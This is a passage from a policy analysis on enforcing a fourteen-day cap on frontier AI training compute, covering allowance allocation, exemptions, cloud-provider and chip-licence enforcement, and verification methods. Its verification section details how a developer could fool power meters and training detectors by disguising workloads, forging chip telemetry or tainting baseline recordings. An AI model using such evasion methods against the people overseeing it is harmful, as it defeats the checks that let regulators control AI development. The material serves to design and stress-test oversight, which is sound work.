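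Trading makes more sense when the aim is to reduce total computing cheaply. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes trading for AI deployment, to cut emissions and let smaller companies earn money from being efficient. It describes two common ways of giving out free allowances. Grandfathering multiplies each company's past use by a fixed fraction, so a fraction of 0.6 gives the pro rata column. Benchmarking bases a company's allowance on its output and how efficiently the regulator thinks it should produce that output. This rewards efficiency, but the total allowance rises when companies produce more, so benchmarking couldn't hold the five buyers to 60,000 chips. Two weeks is also too short for most companies to become much more efficient.

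A government could auction the allowances instead. That would remove the incentive to inflate baselines, but the richest buyer would probably win most of them. Trading in training allowances defeats the purpose of an order meant to slow the leading developers. Pro rata cuts to training, measured against records from before anyone expected the order, look like the best of these options.

### Exemptions

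The order has to specify whether exempt chips count towards the cap. If 10,000 of the five buyers' 100,000 chips are exempt and count, only 50,000 of the other 90,000 can run, so their cut rises from 40% to 44%. If exempt chips don't count and 60% of the others still run, 64,000 chips run in total.

Hospitals are the easiest case because they mostly use AI through inference, so an order that covers only training needs hardly any exemption for them. A cap on all computing would need a hospital exemption, and a developer might then try to exempt an entire service because some of its users are hospitals. Limiting the exemption to hospital accounts, at their usual level of use, would avoid this.

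Limits are harder to apply to security services, because an agency may have an urgent need for computing that it can't explain in public, and ordinary inspectors may not have clearance to look at it. A developer could also move a training run under a defence contract and refuse to discuss it. As a safeguard, a senior official could sign for a fixed number of chips at named sites, and cleared inspectors could check them. That wouldn't help if the agency itself wanted the more capable model that the order was meant to delay.

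An exemption for safety research is the most open to abuse, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would like to protect safety work even during its initial stop, but expects this to complicate the rule. Requiring publication would do little to prevent abuse during a fourteen-day order, since much of the research would appear after the order had ended. A small fixed quota is safer. If the five buyers could use 5% of their normal 100,000 chips for safety work and misused all of it, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks at the speed assumed earlier, or 2.4% of the example training run. Any tests that the government requires before it lifts the limit should have priority within that quota.

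### Lifting the limit

If a limit ends on a fixed date, the danger may not have passed by then, but the government can issue a new order if it has grounds for one. A limit that ends only when developers meet a safety condition matches the duration of the danger more closely, but someone has to decide when they have met it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard that triggered the pause. They also expect the other developers to want to restart before the one whose model caused the problem. An auditor or regulator is therefore better placed to decide than the developers. For a fourteen-day order, a fixed date with the possibility of earlier release would work well.

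Buyers could also return in stages. The five might go from 60,000 chips to 80,000 for a week, then back to 100,000. Each buyer would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of normal computing during the extra week at 80%. Inspectors would have a chance to catch problems before everyone was back at full speed, and demand on the electricity grid would return more gradually.

The main risk after a long limit is a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, because companies keep receiving chips and their researchers keep having ideas during the limit. The AI Futures Project calls this build-up "dry tinder". It worries most about the build-up under international agreements, which could last for years, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage countries from breaking out of them.

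The build-up over two weeks would be small. If a company's compute doubles and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the two gains together would let it train about 7% faster after a fourteen-day stop and nearly two and a half times as fast after a six-month one. These rates are assumptions, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly while researchers couldn't run large experiments.

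After a short stop, a buyer is more likely to catch up by moving chips from other work, as in the first section's example. UA.News reports that Anthropic also expects to recover some of its six-week delay because smaller research projects are continuing. For fourteen days after release, an order could limit each interrupted run to the number of chips it was using before the stop. The buyer then couldn't double the run's chips straight away, although the run would still benefit from anything the buyer's researchers had learned during the stop.

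## Should the buyer, the cloud provider or the chip carry out the order?

Once the government has set each buyer's share, the excess chips have to stop running. The buyer's staff can shut them down, the cloud provider can withdraw the excess machines it rents to the buyer, or a control built into the chips could stop them. For a limit in the next year, it is best for the buyer to stop its own work and for the provider to withdraw any excess machines still running after a deadline. Controls in the chip might eventually be harder to evade, but they are years away.

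### The buyer

The buyer's staff can carry out the order with less disruption than any outsider could, because they know which jobs are running, which can wait and which customers depend on them. They can save a checkpoint, move urgent work to the remaining chips and shut down the rest cleanly.

The buyer loses by obeying, and it could delay without openly defying the order. For example, it could spend a day asking which runs the order covers while its training continued at full speed. Delays also happen in good faith, as when OpenAI's staff hesitated over stopping an agent in September.

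Preparation would prevent most unintentional delays. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut systems down, but someone also has to be ready to use it. Each buyer could give the regulator the names of two people with written authority to stop any run without asking the chief executive. One of them would always be on call. They would need a short procedure that lists every cluster and its operator, the order in which to stop the jobs, and who warns the customers. Because buyers' holdings can change within weeks, someone has to keep the list of clusters current.

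The buyer should then practise on a real run. In a useful drill, the regulator would call without warning, the buyer would stop a working cluster for an hour, and an outsider would time it. For the 100,000-chip run, each drill would cost about $340,000 in idle chips and $140,000 in lost work and restarting, at the prices used earlier. Four drills a year would cost a little more than Anthropic has agreed to pay for one hour of the Colossus data centres. But a drill only shows that the buyer can stop, and the buyer may behave differently when stopping for two weeks would mean losing a lead.

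### The compute provider

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's machines without the customer's help. Electricity cuts were most dependable when the utility opened the circuit itself, and cloud companies already have plenty of experience reclaiming interruptible machines.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers. As securers, they protect data centres and the models inside them from theft. As record keepers, they record who used which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and compare customers' declarations with the records. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access. Banks already play similar roles when they identify customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. A short-notice limit mainly needs enforcement, but a provider can't enforce a buyer's share without good records of which accounts belong to that buyer.

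A cloud provider can count a customer's chips accurately and make a good guess at whether they are training a model, without reading the customer's data. Billing records show the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges between them and little traffic to the outside internet. The provider normally can't see the code, the training data or the purpose of the work.

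This makes a cap on chips much easier for a provider to enforce than a stop on a named model. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, but found that providers couldn't act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a buyer trains models and serves customers from the same account, the provider may have to cut off both. The government could avoid this by requiring large buyers, before any emergency, to run the two on separately registered clusters.

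### Checking who the customer is

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, noted that other industries already make similar checks. According to *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist, 2024), providers would have had to report foreign customers' training of large, potentially dangerous models within 15 days.

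The proposal would also have let Commerce order providers to cut off a foreign customer, or a whole country's customers, over a pattern of malicious cyber activity. But providers would have had 180 days to comply, nearly thirteen times the length of a fourteen-day limit.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. He left in place the other, issued in 2021 during his first term, so the revocation did not remove the whole legal basis. The Commerce Department had not finalised the rules as of March 2024, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Business groups had opposed the rules. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, burdensome and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services on a large scale.

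In November 2026 Commerce issued a different rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A data centre abroad now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

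The rule gives Commerce no power to reduce everyone's computing, and even its narrower purpose may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. But the rule should make providers better at identifying their users, which a compute limit requires. If a foreign data centre can't supply enough information about its users, Commerce will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. Operators may therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains.

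Buyers can evade identity checks, as Fist also notes, because anyone who can afford a frontier training run can afford shell companies and false documents. This matters little on the first day of a limit, when providers can recognise OpenAI without checking its documents, but it matters more once the order is in force and a buyer wants to rent extra chips under an unfamiliar name.

### Owners, resellers and rivals

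Provider enforcement works best when the provider and the buyer are separate companies. The five leading developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, accounted for about 2.9 million (48%), and most of the rest belonged to the developer using it or to its parent. Counting these owners as providers, as Heim and colleagues do, closes a legal loophole, but the company would still be enforcing the order against itself.

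When a buyer rents from several providers, the government has to give each provider its own limit, and it has to know about all the contracts to do so. Suppose buyer A from the previous section, whose limit is 24,000 chips, rents 25,000 from one provider and 15,000 from another. If the government tells both providers that A may run 24,000, the first will withdraw 1,000 chips and the second none, leaving A with 39,000. Separate limits of, for example, 15,000 and 9,000 would hold A to 24,000.

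Resellers can hide the buyer. When Microsoft rents capacity from a smaller cloud company and resells it, the company running the data centre may know only that Microsoft is the customer. An order would have to pass down the chain of contracts to the company that can switch off the machines. A register linking each large cluster to its final user would save hours.

Many providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents Colossus to Anthropic while its own AI division trains models. A provider might cut a rival's compute early, restore it late or learn something useful from the rival's usage records. It might also enforce the order leniently against a customer that pays it billions of dollars. The government could reduce both risks by specifying the number of chips and the times in the order, so that the provider has no discretion, and by having staff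 outside the provider's AI division carry out the order.

Existing contracts may also be an obstacle, because a provider that withdraws reserved chips could be sued for breach. A lawful order would probably be a good defence, but few companies would want to rely on it without legal advice. A standard clause would settle the question in advance by letting the provider curtail service on receiving a valid order. The clause would also require resellers to put the same term in their own contracts and allow the provider to share usage records with the regulator. It would also have to specify who pays for the idle chips. Interruptible gas customers have accepted clauses of this kind for decades, though in return for a lower price.

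### What the provider may look at

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable government searches. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines when the amendment would apply to a cloud provider.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind a private company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. If the law requires the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent, and the amendment then applies. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. In one, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because the law required it to report any such images it found but not to look for them. By the same reasoning, a duty to report training runs that the provider already knows about is fairly safe, while a duty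 to inspect customers' training data could make the provider a government agent.

Privacy protection also depends on the type of information. The Supreme Court has held that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for ordinary business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way. But Lu argues that customers can reasonably expect encrypted files to stay private. Courts haven't settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone doesn't create a right to privacy.

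Some cloud services go further and use confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the chip that the provider can't read. To read that data, the provider would have to build a way around its own security. Lu thinks a law requiring this would probably violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's phone, but the FBI got in by other means before the court had fully resolved the matter. The compelled-speech argument seems less certain than the one about usage records, because several scholars think purely functional code isn't speech.

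Enforcing a cap on chips requires only the records that Lu considers safe. Exemptions cause more trouble. If an order exempts safety research, a provider would have to read the customer's work to tell whether it qualified, so the government should have someone else check.

### Licences that expire

A chip-level control would not depend on the willingness of the buyer or the provider. One design is a time-limited licence, which could work like this:

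1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key, which proves the chip's identity.
2. The chip's owner requests a licence, and the licensing authority signs one that names the chip and sets an expiry date.
3. A security processor beside the AI chip checks the signature and lets the chip run.
4. The owner renews the licence before it expires.
5. During a compute limit, the authority stops renewing licences for the chips that have to stop.

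Unlike a remote off switch, an expiring licence doesn't require the authority to reach the chip. An owner could avoid a shutdown message by disconnecting the chip from the network, but the chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the order takes effect. The table assumes that the order requires a full stop for fourteen days without notice, and that licence expiry dates are spread evenly across the chips.

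| Licence length | Chips off when the order ends | Computing prevented over the 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 96% |
| 7 days | 100% | 75% |
| 14 days | 100% | 50% |
| 30 days | 47% | 23% |
| 90 days | 16% | 8% |

A short-notice limit would therefore need licences that expire after about a day. If the licensing system failed for longer than that, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those serving hospitals.

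*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version, in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in and out. The processor could enforce many rules, such as a limit on the compute used to train a model, or a requirement to hold a current licence for any job above a certain size. It could also prove to an outsider, without revealing the model, that the owner had followed a rule. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

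Unless the processor received regular software updates, perhaps every three months, it would block the chip. Authorities could use the updates to change the rules, and could shorten the interval between updates if necessary. But the shorter interval would presumably take effect on each chip only at its next update, so authorities would have to shorten it well before an emergency.

### What exists in 2026

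Some of the components are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing and can prove its identity cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of using this feature to check where H100s were. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip's reply time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

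None of this is a working licence system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates monitoring or restricting AI through chip hardware as low in technological readiness, a rating for ideas that lack even a working prototype. It gives data-centre controls its highest rating, for measures that face no remaining technological obstacle. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

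American legislation is moving towards tracking chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3, 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the act, which a House committee approved 42–0 in March, did not force manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Because the act concerns exports, it would do little about chips in American data centres.

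Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where Nvidia's processors are. The software would help a government find chips but not stop them.

### Replacing the installed chips

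Even a law passed now would take years to affect most computing. The original Senate version of the act, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, allowed a year to study further controls, including ways to verify workloads, and up to two more years before they became compulsory. On that timetable, they would take effect around the end of 2029.

Older chips would remain in use after that. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, every new chip has the control and nobody retires an old one. Controlled chips would provide half of all compute after one year and three-quarters after two, at the end of 2031. There would still be millions of uncontrolled chips, and the example training run needs only 100,000. Replacing them early would be extremely expensive because, at that growth rate, it would take the equivalent of the first year's entire output of new chips.

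### Who holds the switch?

Security is the most immediate objection to chip-level controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks could compromise the systems that rely on the chips. A security failure in a licence system would do more harm. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences that cancelled the limit, and an attacker who disabled the licensing servers could stop data centres across the world.

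A government could also abuse the system by refusing to renew the licences of a company it disliked. The company's chips would then stop before a court heard the case. Petrie and colleagues suggest irrevocably allowing some workloads, which would protect ordinary users but probably not a frontier developer.

Foreign customers have even more reason to worry. A data centre in Brazil or Singapore would be buying chips that officials in Washington could turn off, and there is a precedent in the June order that cut off every foreign user of Claude Fable 5. Such customers might prefer Chinese chips. Petrie and colleagues propose making the design open source so anyone could inspect it, and letting a group of states control the rules jointly. Joint control should make the system easier to trust, but several governments would have to agree before a limit could start, which could easily take longer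 than the emergency allows.

### Which could work within a year?

| | Buyer | Compute provider | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once staff decide to act | Minutes to hours, if contracts and records are ready | About a day with one-day licences, months with 90-day ones |
| Coverage | Every buyer the order names, including those with their own data centres | Mainly rented chips, about half of what the five leading developers use | Only new chips that have the control |
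| Reliability | Poor without outside checks | Good for rented chips, poor when the provider is also the buyer | Potentially high, but unproven |
| Danger of misuse | Low | Moderate, especially when the provider is a competitor | High, since one authority could stop many companies |
| Usable within a year | Yes | Yes, for rented chips | No |

The buyer and the provider have complementary strengths, so an order should use both. It might give the buyer six hours to choose what to keep running and get down to its limit, then require each provider to withdraw any chips beyond its assigned number. The buyer would have good reason to stop work cleanly itself, because the provider's cut would be cruder. Congress would need to authorise this, but the technology exists and the contracts could be ready in months.

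Companies that own their data centres need a different backstop. The government could station an engineer at each large site, with the authority and equipment to disconnect racks after the same six hours. The five leading developers have few enough sites for this to be practical, and the engineer could count the racks still running without seeing the company's code.

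## How can an inspector tell whether a buyer stayed under the limit?

An inspector can check a complete shutdown with a power meter, because chips that are switched off use no electricity. A limit on training alone is much harder to check. Training and inference use the same chips and can draw the same power, so the inspector also has to find out what the chips were doing.

Compute is harder to meter than gas. A gas meter measures the quantity that a curtailment order limits, and it doesn't matter whether the customer burned the gas in a boiler or a furnace. No outside meter counts FLOP, and an inspector would also have to know what the computation was for, since the same calculation may be legal if it serves a customer and illegal if it trains a model.

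The table lists the main methods. The last column gives rough estimates of how soon a government could use each one on its own companies.

| Method | What it can prove | Maturity | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | An upper limit on total computing | Ordinary technology, but the limit is loose at a busy site | Now |
| Network monitoring | That many chips are working on one job | Providers already count traffic; secure taps need development | Now for traffic counts, years for taps |
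| Workload classification | That a chip is probably training | Good results on small systems and in simulation | Pilots within a year |
| Compute accounting | That no large block of chip-hours lacks an explanation | Companies have the records, but outsiders must check them | Months |
| Re-running samples | That a declared job really ran | Needs a trusted cluster and repeatable results | A year or more |
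| Small, restricted groups of chips | That the chips can't easily join a large training run | Existing parts, little testing | Months, after changes to the network |
| Embedded auditors | What the company's own systems show | One working case since October 2026 | Weeks to months |
| Whistleblowers | That a particular violation happened | Common in other industries | Now, with legal protection |

### What a power reading proves

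Suppose a site uses energy *E* while the limit is in force. Part of it, *E₀*, goes to cooling, networks and chips that are on but idle. If each FLOP takes energy *r*, the site did (*E* − *E₀*)/*r* FLOP. The inspector can read *E* from a meter but knows *E₀* and *r* only within a range. Using the lowest plausible values of both gives the most computing the site could have done.

The 100,000-chip training run draws about 140 MW. If 40 MW of that is idle draw and overhead, the other 100 MW supports 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 2.5 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. Suppose the government orders a full stop, the buyer switches off the racks, and the meter reads 5 MW. If the building needs at least 4 MW for other purposes, at most 1 MW is left for computing. That allows at most 1% of the run's normal speed, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in fourteen days, which is less than 0.5% of the whole run.

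Power readings put a much looser limit on hidden computing if the buyer leaves the chips on but idle. If idle draw could be between 35 and 45 MW, a reading of 45 MW might mean either that nothing is running or that the buyer is secretly computing at 10% of normal speed. An order for a full stop should therefore require the buyer to switch the racks off. The meters have to cover on-site generators as well as the grid connection.

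When a site is busy with permitted work, a power reading is very weak evidence that the buyer stayed under the limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation a buyer could hide. The energy needed for one operation varies with the chip's voltage, the number format and the values being multiplied, all of which the buyer controls. A dishonest buyer can run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

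For example, suppose a buyer declares 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference, which could honestly take between 2 and 3 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. The inspector has to accept a reading based on the higher figure. If the buyer actually uses the lower one, it saves enough energy for another 10²⁵ FLOP at the same low cost. That is a tenth of the example training run. In general, the hidden work can be as large as

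(*D* × (*r*max − *r*min) + Δ*E₀*) / *r*hidden,

where *D* is the declared work, Δ*E₀* is the uncertainty in the overhead and *r*hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues found that an inspector with only a power record from Nvidia A100 chips could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times everything the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that the chip processes twice as fast. The estimate assumes the best case for the buyer at every step, but even one specific schedule, designed to use the same energy as honest work, could hide at least 41%.

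The figure falls to 5.9% if the inspector can re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, among other restrictions. For 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of rated capacity over fourteen days would still be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. The calculation holds only if the declared work actually ran, which the inspector has to check separately.

### Telling training from inference

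Power use tends to follow a regular rhythm during training. The chips calculate, then use less power while they exchange results, so a large site's demand rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular during inference because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Four experiments tried to detect training from patterns in power use or similar readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole site and tracked the rhythm of power use as it drifted. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves,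 such as temperature, power and memory use, from nine types of GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a chip doing permitted work, then flagged later readings that looked different.

| Experiment | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% within a day |
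| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari, up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson, one chip | At least 99.9% of training detected, with 0.6% false alarms when a model was generating text | All 188 training episodes hidden among inference detected |

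The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixed inference with training that changed only a small add-on to the model. They added a rule to check for a brief dip in power when the model updated its weights. The four disguises they tested reduced the buyer's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

In the simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. This didn't slow the chips down, but it made learning less efficient. In a small real training run, the model needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a frontier model, a buyer who secretly trained through a fourteen-day stop would gain only about a week of progress.

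In their hardest test, Rahman and Tajdari gave the cheater a copy of an earlier version of their training detector. The detector caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable ways. This is encouraging, since frontier training always uses many chips. But software on the machine reports the readings, so a company that owns its chips could forge them. Forgery is less of a problem for a cloud provider, because its tenants don't control the underlying machine.

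The inspector's own probe avoids this problem but needs physical access. Kimpson's method also needs honest recordings of every kind of permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle. Recordings contaminated with training are worse because the detector can fail unnoticed. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable.

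An alarm from this method means only that the work was undeclared. The work could be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake. In the experiment, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or combine the readings.

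These results justify pilots but not penalties. The largest tests on real hardware used eight chips, and nobody has published a test on a working frontier data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already consists partly of inference, so an inspector who sees a chip generating text may be looking at one stage of a training run.

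### Network traffic and restricted groups

Cloud providers already monitor the traffic between chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists certain patterns in that traffic as signs of frontier training. Traffic counts can show that thousands of chips are working together, which would contradict a claim that small groups of chips are each serving customers separately.

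A network tap goes further by copying the data itself, so a trusted device can compare it with the declared job. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Engineers also have to design taps that neither the company nor the inspector could misuse.

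The inspector could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips inside a group would communicate at full speed, but each group's connection to the outside would be just fast enough to carry customers' questions and the model's answers.

To train one model across many groups, the chips would have to exchange updates to its weights through these slow connections. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. That would take more than five and a half hours at an assumed limit of 100 megabytes per second, whereas large training runs normally exchange updates about once a second. A group of 128 H100s training on its own could do only about 6 × 10²² FLOP in fourteen days.

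Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. But it needs inspectors on site to make sure nobody reconnects the groups. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken the restriction, and a group could still generate data for later training. The restriction would suit a site that mainly serves customers, but not one that has to switch between training and inference every few weeks.

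### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting means matching a buyer's declared workloads against the total capacity of its chips to check that they explain every large use. Over fourteen days, 100,000 chips can provide 33.6 million chip-hours. The buyer would list the chip-hours it used for each job and the number of chips it switched off. The inspector would then compare the list with billing records, power readings and the number of racks.

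The chip-hours that the buyer can't account for must be too few for a serious violation. If they make up 5% of the total, the buyer could have used those 1.68 million chip-hours for 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

An inspector can use sales to check a company's claims about customer inference. If the company says that 27,000 chips were serving customers, but the answers it billed for would normally need only 20,000, it must account for the other 7,000. Some may have been waiting for requests, so the inspector would need to know how busy the service usually is.

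An inspector can check other entries by re-running part of the declared job. The buyer hands over the job's code, data and a checkpoint, and the inspector repeats that part on a separate cluster to see whether the results match. A match shows that the declared job produces those results. Small differences can appear even when everyone is honest, because chips may do the same additions in a different order. Baker and colleagues treat these differences as a problem that still needs technical work.

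The inspector can't re-run everything, but a fairly small number of random samples is enough to catch a large violation. Suppose undeclared work fills 5% of the buyer's chip-hours. Each sample has a 95% chance of missing it, so the chance that 60 samples all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which gives the inspector about a 95% chance of catching the violation. If undeclared work fills only 1% of chip-hours, the inspector needs about 300 samples for the same chance.

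This assumes that the inspector always recognises a violation in the sample. If the inspector used a classifier that recognised only 43% of disguised training, the bottom of Rahman and Tajdari's range, 60 samples would catch the violation 73% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 138 samples.

The samples also have to cover the whole period. A buyer could run every chip for the first 17 hours, using 5% of its chip-hours, and then obey the order. An inspector who took all 60 samples in the second week would find nothing wrong.

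Re-running training can be slow. Half an hour of the example run uses 50,000 chip-hours, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips 50 hours to repeat. Sixty such samples would take more than four months. If each sample covered only ten seconds, the same cluster could finish all 60 in about 17 hours, but the buyer would have to save the run's exact state at the start of each sample. Answers to customers are much easier to repeat because each needs only a few chips for a short time.

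### False alarms

Even a test with a low false alarm rate will wrongly flag some compliant buyers if an inspector runs it enough times. If an inspector tests 200 compliant buyers once each and the false alarm rate is 1%, the test will wrongly flag two of them on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Testing all 200 buyers daily for fourteen days would produce 28 false alarms on average.

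Suppose that two of the 200 buyers are cheating and the test catches both. The inspector will flag about four buyers, and only about half will be guilty. The inspector should therefore check each flagged buyer again before anyone considers a penalty.

A second test with an independent 1% error rate would reduce the expected number of false accusations from two to about 0.02. But repeating the same test may not help, because a permitted workload that looks like training once will probably look like training again. A better follow-up to a suspicious power reading is a different kind of check, such as asking an auditor to look up the job.

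### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with access to the company's systems can often learn in minutes what a power meter can't show. The software that assigns jobs to chips shows which team is running each job, how many chips it uses and when it started. The auditor can compare this with the power readings and ask an engineer about anything odd.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR this kind of access in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the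 METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators on a lower tier have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

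The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic chose its evaluator. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. For a compute limit, the government should choose the auditors, and they should report violations to the regulator immediately.

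Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in whole teams and have decades of established practice behind them. He expects METR to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

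That objection is fair for a general review of Anthropic's safety, but checking a compute limit is a narrower task, and six people might manage it with a complete list of clusters and good software. METR's work so far doesn't show whether they could, because its published role concerns risks, incidents and safety practices rather than chip use. An auditor who relies on the company's job records can miss a cluster the company left out of them, so someone still has to count the racks and read the meters.

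The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with the audit. The company could delete the systems' memory afterwards, which would make it safer to show them confidential code. The inspector would need to be sure that the company hadn't tampered with the systems, particularly if the company had built them.

### Whistleblowers

Hiding a large training run requires some employees to keep quiet. Engineers manage the cluster, researchers watch the results, and finance staff may notice that the electricity bill hasn't fallen. An anonymous tip exposed the Ketchup Caddy fraud after the grid operator's checks had failed to catch it.

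The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting it while the limit is in force, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 50 people and 40% with ten. But employees influence each other, and those who own company shares may have a strong reason to stay silent. As AI systems take over more of the work, a company may need fewer human accomplices.

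Governments can quickly set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers. They can offer rewards, ban retaliation and let inspectors interview staff in private. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection might be enough to verify a company's use of compute if penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors as well. A lack of reports is very weak evidence that a buyer complied, so whistleblowers are most useful for directing inspectors to violations they would otherwise miss.

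### Why a fourteen-day limit is harder to check

Most research on verification concerns longer agreements. Baker and colleagues, for example, designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Over that time, an inspector can take many samples, investigate alarms and still find a violation before the training run ends.

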